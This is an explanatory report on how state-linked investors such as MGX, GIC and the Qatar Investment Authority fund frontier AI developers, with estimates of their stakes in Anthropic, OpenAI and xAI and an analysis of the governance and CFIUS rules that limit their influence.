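# State-linked investment and the control and openness of advanced AI

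## What are state-linked capital, control and openness?

State-linked capital is money that comes from a government, or from a fund or company that a government owns, controls or chiefly finances. Over the past few years, a good deal of it has gone to companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. These companies spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and data centres, and states with oil revenue or industrial ambitions have put up part of the money. The states get a share of any profits, but it is less clear what else they get. They might gain some say over who can use a model, who can inspect it, and whether anyone outside the company gets a copy.

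Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the oil wealth of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI through its AI investment company, MGX, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). All three American developers sell access to their leading models but do not let the public download them. Yet in September 2026 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university in Abu Dhabi, released six models that anyone may download, under the name K2 Horizon. The university's president, Eric Xing, argued that important technology should be "built with the world, not kept from it", according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a notice from the UAE's state news agency, WAM.

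A division of labour between institutions doesn't fully explain this, because the institutions overlap. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, was a founding partner of MGX and also helped to launch an earlier open model, the second edition of K2 Think (WAM, *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition*, 2026). Abu Dhabi's example shows no simple built-in preference in state money for either closed or open models.

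### The forms that state money takes

The most familiar form of state-linked capital is the sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund such as Norway's Government Pension Fund Global or the Qatar Investment Authority. The government supplies the money, often from oil and gas, and the fund's managers invest it for a long-term return. Semafor reported that the Qatari fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

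An Abu Dhabi government council announced the creation of MGX in March 2024, with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners (notice reproduced in the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs it, but much of the money it invests belongs to outside investors. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) describes investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, and NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* presents this outside capital as the difference between MGX and traditional Gulf funds, which mostly invest government money. MGX is therefore best described as a state-sponsored manager. Answering to outside clients gives such a manager a reason to put returns ahead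 of politics, but the clients' money also lets the state back its choices with far more capital than it contributed.

State-owned operating companies also invest. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, put $3 billion into xAI (Fortune, 2026).

In China, the state typically invests through government guidance funds. A ministry or local government puts in part of the capital, invites state banks, state firms and private investors to supply the rest, and names the industries that the fund must support. Managers then pick the companies. Because the fund has a policy aim from the start, it may accept a poor return on an investment that serves that aim. The most important guidance fund for AI developers is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the National AI fund), which began work in early 2025.

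A public investment bank lends to and invests in businesses under a mandate to develop a country's economy. France's Bpifrance, for example, has joined MGX and the French developer Mistral in a plan for up to three gigawatts of computing capacity. A government can also hold shares directly. In August 2025, the United States agreed to take an $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel (OPB, *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company*, 2025). A small state holding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto, is called a golden share.

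### Open, closed and audited models

A model's weights, for practical purposes the same as its parameters, are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its output. The smallest K2 Horizon model has 0.9 billion of them and the largest has 375 billion. Anyone with a copy of the weights, which the developer cannot take back, can run the model without permission. They can also train it further on their own data and, in doing so, remove refusals that the developer trained in.

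An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner. The developer can therefore log what people do, refuse some requests, cut off an account or withdraw the model.

"Open-weight" means only that a model's weights are published. With the weights alone, an outsider can run and modify the model but cannot repeat its training or check what went into it. For K2 Horizon, MBZUAI published the weights, code, training data and methodology under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. People in the field usually call this kind of release "fully open" or, more loosely, "open-source".

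Some developers offer a model only to chosen users, such as vetted security firms or a government agency, which is called restricted release. The weights normally stay on the developer's machines, though a developer may install them on a customer's machines under contract. The model is still closed because the public cannot download it. The same company can release some models openly and keep others closed. For example, it can publish a small model, or last year's, while keeping its best one closed. Counting releases is therefore misleading unless the count accounts for how capable each model was.

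In an audit, someone outside the developer examines a model or the developer itself against stated criteria. The auditor might test whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, or check whether the developer's security would stop a thief from copying the weights. An auditor who can study the weights learns more than one who can only send prompts, but both need the developer's documents to learn much about its internal conduct.

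It is tempting to treat publication as a kind of audit, and it isn't one. MBZUAI said that independent researchers could inspect and reproduce every stage of K2 Think's development. That is an invitation. An audit happens only when somebody outside accepts it, examines the model against criteria and reports what they found. Openness and auditing can therefore vary separately:

| | No outside audit | Outside audit |
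|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone can download and alter the model, but nobody outside the developer has examined it against stated criteria. | An outside examiner reports on the model, and others can download it and repeat many of the tests. |
| Closed model | Users reach the model through a service and rely on the developer's own account of its safety. | The developer gives an examiner special access, while the public still gets only the service. |

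The findings of either sort of audit may no longer hold after a user retrains an open-weight model or a developer updates a closed one. A large investor could also obtain a thorough audit for its own use, and the public might never hear of it. That would make the system more controlled without making it more accountable to outsiders.

### How an investor can influence a company

The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to the influence that comes with it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk, defines control as any power to decide important matters at a company, "whether or not exercised". Under the rule (eCFR, *§ 800.208 Control*), that power can come from votes, board representation, proxy voting, a special share, contracts, or an arrangement between investors to act together.

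The rule's worked examples are more instructive than its definition of control. A foreign fund with 7% of the voting shares controls a company if it also acquires the right to terminate the company's significant contracts. A foreign company with 9% also has control if it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13%, one board seat out of seven and only standard minority protections does not have control. An investor with 20% that has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive does not have control either.

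Voting is only one route to influence, and probably not the main one here, since shareholders seldom vote on whether to publish a model. A board seat lets the investor's nominee hear plans early and argue about them. A veto lets the investor stop something, though not start it. Information rights can let an investor see unpublished technical work, which may be more useful to a state than dividends. US rules subject even non-controlling foreign stakes in sensitive businesses to review when they carry this kind of access, a board or observer seat, or any involvement beyond voting in decisions about critical technologies. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* includes decisions on the "release" of such technologies, so a foreign investor's say over publishing a model's weights could be covered if the weights counted as a critical technology.

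Investors can also control a company jointly. In another example from eCFR, five foreign investors hold 10% each. They control the company if they vote as a bloc, but not if they have no arrangement to act together. Officials also consider whether the investors are agencies of the same state, which is relevant to any government that invests through several funds.

A fund adds a layer between investors and the companies it invests in. A general partner that contributes 2% of a partnership's money but has sole authority over its decisions controls it, while two limited partners with 49% each may have no control. A further example in the eCFR shows that a limited partner can even sit on a fund's advisory board without bringing its indirect investment under review, provided it gets no technical information, board rights or part in the company's decisions. If MGX's fund follows this usual pattern,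 its managers hold whatever influence the fund has over the AI companies, and its outside investors have little.

The remaining routes need no formal power over the company. An investment contract can include conditions, such as a promise to commission outside testing or to build a data centre in the investor's country. These contracts are mostly confidential, so the absence of a published condition is only weak evidence that none exists.

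The prospect of future investment can also give an investor influence. Varghese wrote in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX's part in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round was its fifth follow-on investment in the company. A company that expects to ask the same investor for money again next year has a reason to keep it content, regardless of the contract's terms. The strength of that reason depends on who else is willing to invest. Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, can now sell new shares to the public, which should weaken any one backer's threat not to invest.

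Control of sites and power works similarly. In 2024, MGX founded an infrastructure partnership with Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock and BlackRock's infrastructure arm. It aims to raise $30 billion of equity, and xAI later joined as a technology partner, according to BlackRock. A data centre's owner can decide which developer gets capacity first, and at what price, without owning shares in that developer. This need not favour closed models. In the French venture, priority access goes to Mistral, a developer known for its open-weight models.

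Anticipation is the hardest route to observe, because managers guess what an important investor would like and do it unasked, leaving no vote or letter. Semafor reported that Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds and then changed its mind. A company that thought that hard about its investors has presumably also considered what they want, though the same worry could just as well lead it to guard against their influence. Public statements do little to settle the matter. The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026) quotes a social media post from May 2026 in which MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". This might reveal a preference that Anthropic's managers will bear in mind, or it might equally be polite praise for work the company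 was doing anyway.

### Owner, regulator, customer and supplier

Governments can also pressure companies without investing in them. As a regulator, a government makes rules that bind a company regardless of who owns it. As a customer, it attaches terms to its contracts and can take its business elsewhere. As a supplier of computing, it provides or licenses the chips, land and electricity that a developer needs.

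In its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon exerted pressure as a customer, not a shareholder. Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models (Wingfield, Woo and colleagues, *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political*). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk (Fortune, 2026). This was about as forceful as government pressure on an AI developer has been. In August a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

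The roles are harder to separate in Intel's case. The US government's stake is formally passive. It has no board seat or information rights, and it votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. But OPB reported that analysts wondered whether companies hoping to please the president would order more Intel chips. If they did, it would be because the government has both power over those companies and a new interest in Intel's success, and neither alone would have the same effect.

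One role can also lead to another. The Indian government supplies computing to domestic developers and could reportedly take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return for public support. The opinion piece *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions this case and argues that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between those roles.

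The UAE comes close to filling all four roles. It invests through MGX, writes its own AI rules, and is to host a five-gigawatt computing campus under an agreement with the United States. MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees as what WAM calls "agentic AI experts", which suggests the government will use a great deal of AI.

If a developer accepts investment from MGX in the spring and agrees to outside audits in the autumn, the investment may have led to the audits. But American officials might have demanded them as a condition of sending chips to Abu Dhabi, or a UAE ministry might have asked for them before buying the service. The developer might also have planned the audits all along, and MGX might have chosen it because it was the kind of company that would agree to them. The order of events is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A clause in the investment agreement would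 be much stronger evidence of the investor's influence, as would the use of a veto, or a change that similar companies without state investors did not make.

### The two claims

One claim is that state-linked investment steers AI developers towards controlled or audited systems. Governments fear what hostile users or rival states could do with a powerful model, and a shareholder may lose revenue if the company gives its product away. But private shareholders also dislike losing revenue. The claim therefore holds for states in particular only if companies with state-linked investors behave differently from comparable companies without them, and the difference appears after the investment. If a developer was closed before the investment and stayed closed, the investment did not steer it. The claim also combines control and audits, which are separate in the table above, and investment could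 lead to more control without leading to more audits.

The other claim is that open-weight release spreads capability beyond a few owners. What people can do with a published model depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones and partly on the hardware it needs. K2 Horizon's smallest model is meant for watches and glasses. At two bytes per number, a common storage format, it takes up about 1.8 gigabytes, while the largest takes up about 750. The largest model uses only 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters at each step, which reduces calculation, but all of them must still be available in memory. Storing it at half a byte per number would shrink it to roughly 190 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy, which is still far too much for an ordinary laptop. Anyone may have a copy of the weights, but a much smaller group owns machines that can run them well, so most people who want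 the largest model will rent access from a company that hosts it. WAM lists Amazon's cloud service among the hosts.

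## How much of the leading AI companies do state-linked investors own?

State-linked investors own at least 2% of Anthropic, and perhaps two or three times that. Amazon and Google together own 28%. There is too little public information to estimate, even roughly, the total state-linked share of any other leading developer.

Public information about state-linked stakes is limited because a private company can announce a funding round without naming all its investors or disclosing what each one paid. A company that lists on an American exchange has to publish a prospectus, but the prospectus generally identifies outside shareholders only if they own more than 5%.

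### Who joined which round

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, but accounts differ on MGX's role. NDTV and Varghese call MGX a co-lead. *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*, by Combs, cites Anthropic's statement that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC led the round, with MGX in a second group of five firms. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists GIC and the investment firm Coatue as the leads. These accounts are compatible if GIC and Coatue led the round and MGX was one of several co-leads beneath them.

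In May 2026 Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The announcement, which GIC (2026) posted on its website, lists GIC as one of six co-leads, and MGX and Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, among 18 "significant investors". The Qatar Investment Authority also took part, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, but it isn't among the 18, so the published list evidently doesn't include every investor.

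MGX has backed OpenAI for longer. Khan (2025) reported in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* that MGX had made an "additional major investment" in a round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. NDTV and Varghese both report that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026. MGX also joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, shortly before xAI merged into Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. None of these accounts gives the amount MGX invested.

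GIC is the only state-linked investor in Anthropic whose percentage stake has been reported. It has invested more than $4.5 billion since 2025 and owns about 1%, according to *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times, 2026), which relies on one unnamed person. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists another Abu Dhabi state investor, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, among Anthropic's backers.

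In the table, "unknown" marks a figure that the named sources do not give. It does not mean zero.

| Company | State-linked investor | Round and date | Amount | Share of company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC | $30bn, February 2026 (lead); $65bn, May 2026 (co-lead) | Over $4.5bn in total since 2025 | About 1% in October 2026 | The Business Times; GIC |
| Anthropic | MGX | Stake before 2026; $30bn, February 2026; $65bn, May 2026; stock market listing, November 2026 | Unknown | Unpublished; at least 1.2% to 1.6% by the calculation below | Varghese; Fitzgerald |
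| Anthropic | Temasek | $65bn, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | GIC |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | $65bn, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Zawya |
| Anthropic | Abu Dhabi Investment Council | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fitzgerald |
| OpenAI | MGX | Round at $300bn valuation, 2025; $122bn, March 2026 (co-lead) | Unknown | Unknown | Khan; NDTV |
| xAI (now in SpaceX) | MGX | $20bn, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | NDTV |
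| xAI (now in SpaceX) | Qatar Investment Authority | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Semafor |
| xAI (now in SpaceX) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 2026 | $3bn | Unknown; worked example below | Fortune |
| Mistral | Unknown; MGX and Bpifrance are partners in a computing venture, which is not a shareholding | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Varghese |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

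The last row reflects a lack of evidence, so it doesn't show that the Chinese state has no stake. For Z.ai and MiniMax, readers can check exact holdings in the prospectuses the companies published for their Hong Kong listings.

### What Anthropic's listing revealed about MGX

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026. At that price, an MGX spokesperson said, the firm's stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. The spokesperson did not say how many shares MGX held or what it had paid for them. But the gain alone is enough to set a minimum, because a gain is the number of shares multiplied by the difference between the current price and the average cost:

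number of shares = $20 billion ÷ ($97.17 − average cost per share)

MGX would have needed about 206 million shares to be $20 billion ahead if it had paid nothing for them, and more if it had paid anything.

MGX owns at least 1.2% or 1.6% of Anthropic, depending on which estimate of the total number of shares is used. The higher figure is based on a total of roughly 13.1 billion shares, since Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* equates Amazon's 1.92 billion shares with about 14.7% of the company. The lower figure is based on about 17.5 billion shares, which is the $1.7 trillion headline valuation in Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* divided by the share price at the first day's close. That valuation presumably also counts staff options and loans that could still convert into shares.

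According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, were the only large outside shareholders that Anthropic disclosed, and it did not name investors holding less than 5%. MGX must therefore own less than 5% of Anthropic.

MGX's stake is probably in a narrower range, between 1.6% and 3.6%, unless it bought very heavily in the listing. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was about two-thirds of its value at the listing price, using the larger share count, so a share bought in May cost roughly $55. If MGX had paid that for its whole stake, it would need about 474 million shares, or 3.6% of the smaller total. It bought some shares earlier at lower prices, which lowers the estimate, and some in the listing at a higher price, which raises it.

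For scale, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds between 241 million and 245 million ordinary voting shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. MGX's minimum holding is not far below that, and it may well hold more than any founder.

In June, *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) described Abu Dhabi as a "part-owner" of Anthropic. This is accurate, but the stake, though substantial at $20 billion or more, is a small part of the company. The $20 billion was a paper gain on one day. Gulf News reported that the shares fell 9% the next day, which would have reduced the gain by at least $1.8 billion.

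### Why a place in a large round says little

The stake an investor gets in a funding round is the money it puts in divided by the company's value after the round, including the new money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a post-round valuation of $965 billion, so the entire round bought 6.7% of the company. Large cloud companies provided $15 billion of that under earlier commitments. The remaining $50 billion bought 5.2%, split among the lead investors, six co-leads, 18 significant investors, three memory-chip makers and any investors the announcement didn't name.

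An investor can lead such a round and still own very little of the company, because leading usually means negotiating the price and terms on behalf of the other investors. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* lists the investment firms Dragoneer and Greenoaks among the leads in May. Each put in $2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable, and that bought about 0.2% of Anthropic. The February round was for a larger share, 7.9% of the company, but Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised part of the money.

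The size of an investor's stake depends more on when it bought than on how much it spent. Menlo Ventures, a private venture capital firm, began backing Anthropic in 2023 and has invested a little over $1 billion. By October 2026 its stake was worth $14 billion, The Business Times reported, or about 1.5% of the company at the May valuation. GIC spent more than four times as much for about 1%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total that Anthropic raised before its listing at $141 billion. GIC supplied more than 3% of that money but got a smaller share of the company because the founders, staff and early backers already held much of it when GIC invested.

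An investor's percentage also shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to someone else. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing and sold another $26 billion of stock privately to technology companies at the same price. The two sales came to about 1.3 billion shares, nearly all of them new, or roughly a tenth of all Anthropic shares afterwards. If GIC bought none of them, its 1% stake is now about 0.9%.

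Combs notes that MGX has taken part in large secondary transactions in OpenAI, in which an investor buys shares from existing shareholders and the company gets no money. A total of MGX's contributions to OpenAI's funding rounds would therefore leave out those shares.

Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI is a useful case to work through, because the amount is public and a merger followed. Suppose xAI was worth $230 billion after the round. Humain's share would have been

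$3 billion ÷ $230 billion = 1.3%.

Now suppose that xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company when SpaceX absorbed it. Humain's share of the new company would have been

1.3% × 1/5 = 0.26%.

Both inputs are assumptions rather than figures from SpaceX's prospectus, but changing them does not affect the result much. If xAI had been worth $200 billion and had made up a quarter of the merged company, Humain would have owned 0.38% of it. SpaceX then sold shares to the public, which would have reduced that percentage further.

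Humain did not necessarily lose money from this. A merger at fair prices gives a shareholder a smaller percentage of a larger company, and the stake can be worth the same as before. But the Saudi company, which could once say it owned more than 1% of an AI developer, would now own a fraction of 1% of a business that also launches rockets.

### Whose money is in MGX's fund?

MGX's first fund closed in 2026 with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes the investors as regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and large institutions. Some of the fund's outside money therefore comes from other governments rather than private investors. A Gulf sovereign fund that committed money to MGX and also bought Anthropic shares directly could have two stakes in Anthropic, with only the direct one in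 its own name.

MGX also invests alongside its Abu Dhabi backers, so a single purchase can combine the fund's money with theirs. MGX bought into OpenAI before the fund closed, and neither MGX nor the developers have published how much of each stake belongs to the fund. Some of the $20 billion gain on Anthropic may therefore belong to a foreign pension fund, for example, rather than to Abu Dhabi.

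Suppose Abu Dhabi supplied 30% of the fund, private investors supplied the rest, and the fund bought 1% of an AI developer. Leaving fees aside, Abu Dhabi would have a claim on 0.3% of the developer's profits, while MGX's managers would exercise whatever rights came with the full 1%.

MGX can be called state-linked mainly because of who controls it. A state fund helped to found it, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the president's brother. The label would still fit even if private investors had supplied most of the money. But treating all the money MGX invests as Abu Dhabi's oil wealth would be a mistake, and a bigger one if MGX grows as planned. NDTV reports that MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion and expects to spend around $10 billion a year.

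Counts of state-linked investment can also miss state money that comes through private funds. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, holds part of his Anthropic stake through a fund run by the American firm Lightspeed Venture Partners, according to Gulf News. Sajwani is a private investor, so his stake isn't state-linked. But a sovereign fund could invest in the same way, and a list of Anthropic's backers would then show only the firm that runs the fund.

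### The corporate investors

Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the listing price. Even if MGX held almost 5% and GIC held 1%, their combined stake would be about a fifth the size of Amazon and Google's.

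Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon chose to keep a cap on its shareholding and left some of the notes unconverted.

Amazon owns so much of Anthropic because those notes convert into shares at low prices, about $2.09 or $5.05 each depending on the year Amazon made the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $2.09, $1 billion buys about 478 million shares, or 3.7% of Anthropic on the smaller share count. At the listing price of $83, it buys 12 million shares, or 0.09%. State-linked investors mostly arrived after the price had risen, and no plausible investment would have given them a stake as large as Amazon's.

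Nvidia and Microsoft own less of Anthropic than Amazon and Google do. Nvidia bought $10 billion of stock, about 0.9% of the company, in the private sale that accompanied the listing. Google also bought $10 billion, and Microsoft and four other companies shared the remaining $6 billion. Nvidia and Microsoft also hold shares from earlier commitments of up to $10 billion and up to $5 billion respectively, but neither reaches the 5% at which Anthropic would have had to name it. Nvidia may therefore own about as much of Anthropic as MGX does.

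Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers as well as its shareholders. They rent it the chips its models run on, and they also resell those models. GIC has begun to combine the two roles on a smaller scale, through a partnership formed in August 2026 with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management to build data centres. Most of the stock that Amazon, Google and the other strategic partners hold has no voting rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

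Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, after backing the company with $13.75 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. That figure predates OpenAI's $122 billion round, so Microsoft's share has since fallen unless it bought enough new stock to maintain it. MGX's share is unknown but very unlikely to be close to Microsoft's. At OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in 2025, a 27% stake would have cost $81 billion, and MGX's entire fund is $49 billion.

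## What say do foreign state investors have in American AI companies?

Foreign state investors have very little formal say in American AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders can outvote all its ordinary shareholders combined, a non-profit foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk dominates SpaceX. American law on foreign investment also gives state funds good reasons not to ask for more power. Informal influence is harder to rule out, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made one of the clearest arguments that it exists.

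### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. An ordinary share usually carries both a claim on profits and a vote on shareholder matters, including who sits on the board. Anthropic divides those rights among five classes of stock, according to its prospectus.

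| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
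| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General votes cover almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares fill the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of those three seats.

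Suppose a sovereign wealth fund owns 4% of the Class A shares. Its share of the general votes is

4% × 49.9% = 2.0%.

The fund has that 2% when shareholders elect the three directors, and no vote on the other four. Even if every other Class A holder voted with it, the founders' single share would defeat them by 50.1% to 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they generally could not change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Selling more stock does not help outsiders either, because the Class F percentage is fixed and new Class A shares dilute only other Class A shares.

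A fund's share of Class A differs from its share of the company because Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N. If their 28% of Anthropic were all Class N and everyone else held Class A, a fund with 2% of the company, which is probably close to MGX's stake, would have 2.8% of Class A and about 1.4% of the general votes. On the same assumption, and with about 17.5 billion Anthropic shares in total, a buyer of all 980 million shares in the November listing would have had roughly 4% of the general votes.

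Based on the holdings Financial Express listed, the co-founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. On the same basis, those shares would add about seven percentage points to their 50.1%.

By this measure MGX has more votes than some companies that are far more important to Anthropic. Nvidia bought only non-voting Class N stock in the private sale alongside the listing, according to the consumer-finance site Financer. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A state fund that bought part of Amazon's holding would therefore get votes that Amazon never had, although those votes would still fall within the 49.9%.

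### When the founders' majority could lapse

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, with one vote each. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The fund in the example would then count for the full 4% of the total vote, with 2% from its own shares and 2% from the Class F share. This should rarely happen while there are seven founders, because a yes-or-no vote could tie only if someone abstained or left.

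The founders can also lose their power. If fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A holders would then decide general votes alone. A 4% stake would matter in a close vote, and a group of state funds voting together would have more influence, though acting together could bring them under CFIUS's joint-control rules.

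They would still find the board hard to change. The Standard (2026) reported that once Class F is gone, the directors will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies have long used to slow hostile takeovers. The trust would also continue to choose most of the directors, since its Class T share never expires.

### How far the trust protects Anthropic from its investors

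The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, four of them filled. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, so an executive of MGX or the Qatari fund probably could not serve.

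Under the original design, the trust chose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees were also entitled to advance notice of certain important board decisions. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion of the trust that its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026.

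Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a product. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), and it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If Anthropic considered publishing a model's weights, its executives would decide, supervised by a board mostly chosen by the trust. An investor could influence that decision more by talking to the executives than by voting.

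Before the prospectus came out, some critics doubted that the trust could resist shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Shareholders trying to abolish the trust might have needed state investors' shares to do so.

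Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. A foreign fund cannot get these shares. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is weaker than it looks, but the people who can get around it already run the company or work there.

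### Who controls OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025 so that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business that investors own. According to OpenAI, the foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove them at any time. A safety committee of the foundation can also require the company to hold back a model. After the reorganisation, the foundation owned about 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft, but its power over the board comes from special rights that do not depend on the size of its stake. MGX could not have obtained the foundation's rights by buying ordinary stock, however much it bought.

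MGX has an indirect connection to OpenAI's board through Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined the board in January 2025. He heads BlackRock's infrastructure arm, which founded the data-centre partnership with MGX in 2024. Ogunlesi isn't MGX's nominee, and OpenAI's directors owe their duties to OpenAI, but he has a business reason to know MGX's views.

SpaceX has no comparable foundation or trust. Its June 2026 listing concentrated power with Musk, according to a Straits Times comparison with Anthropic's listing. MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Humain therefore swapped shares in an AI developer for small stakes in a much larger company that Musk dominates. They cannot outvote him, but they may find him easier to lobby than Anthropic's founders, because they have only one person to persuade and no trust or foundation chooses the directors who supervise him.

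### Why foreign investors stay passive

CFIUS's regulations, 31 CFR Part 800, cover foreign control of an American company. They also cover a minority stake in a company that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, if the stake gives the foreign investor access to unpublished technical information, a board or observer seat, the right to nominate a director, or a part in decisions beyond voting its shares. These minority stakes have no minimum size, so even a fund with 0.5% of such a company comes under CFIUS if its contract gives it one of those rights.

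A stake of several billion dollars can fall outside the rules if it gives the investor neither such rights nor control. A general exemption from the control rules also covers holdings of up to 10% of the votes if the investor bought them solely as a passive investment. The investor loses the exemption if it plans to influence the business or starts to do so.

Whether an AI developer counts as a critical-technology business depends largely on export controls. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. In May, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. If a similar rule returned, a foreign investor with a say over releasing a closed model's weights would have a say over a critical technology. A chatbot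 company may also count as sensitive because its users tell it about their health and finances.

Most of these transactions do not require a filing in advance, although CFIUS can open a review itself, even after the deal has closed. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing when a foreign government has a "substantial interest". This means that the foreign investor is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in the sensitive American business, and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, the 49% test applies to the general partner rather than to the fund's money.

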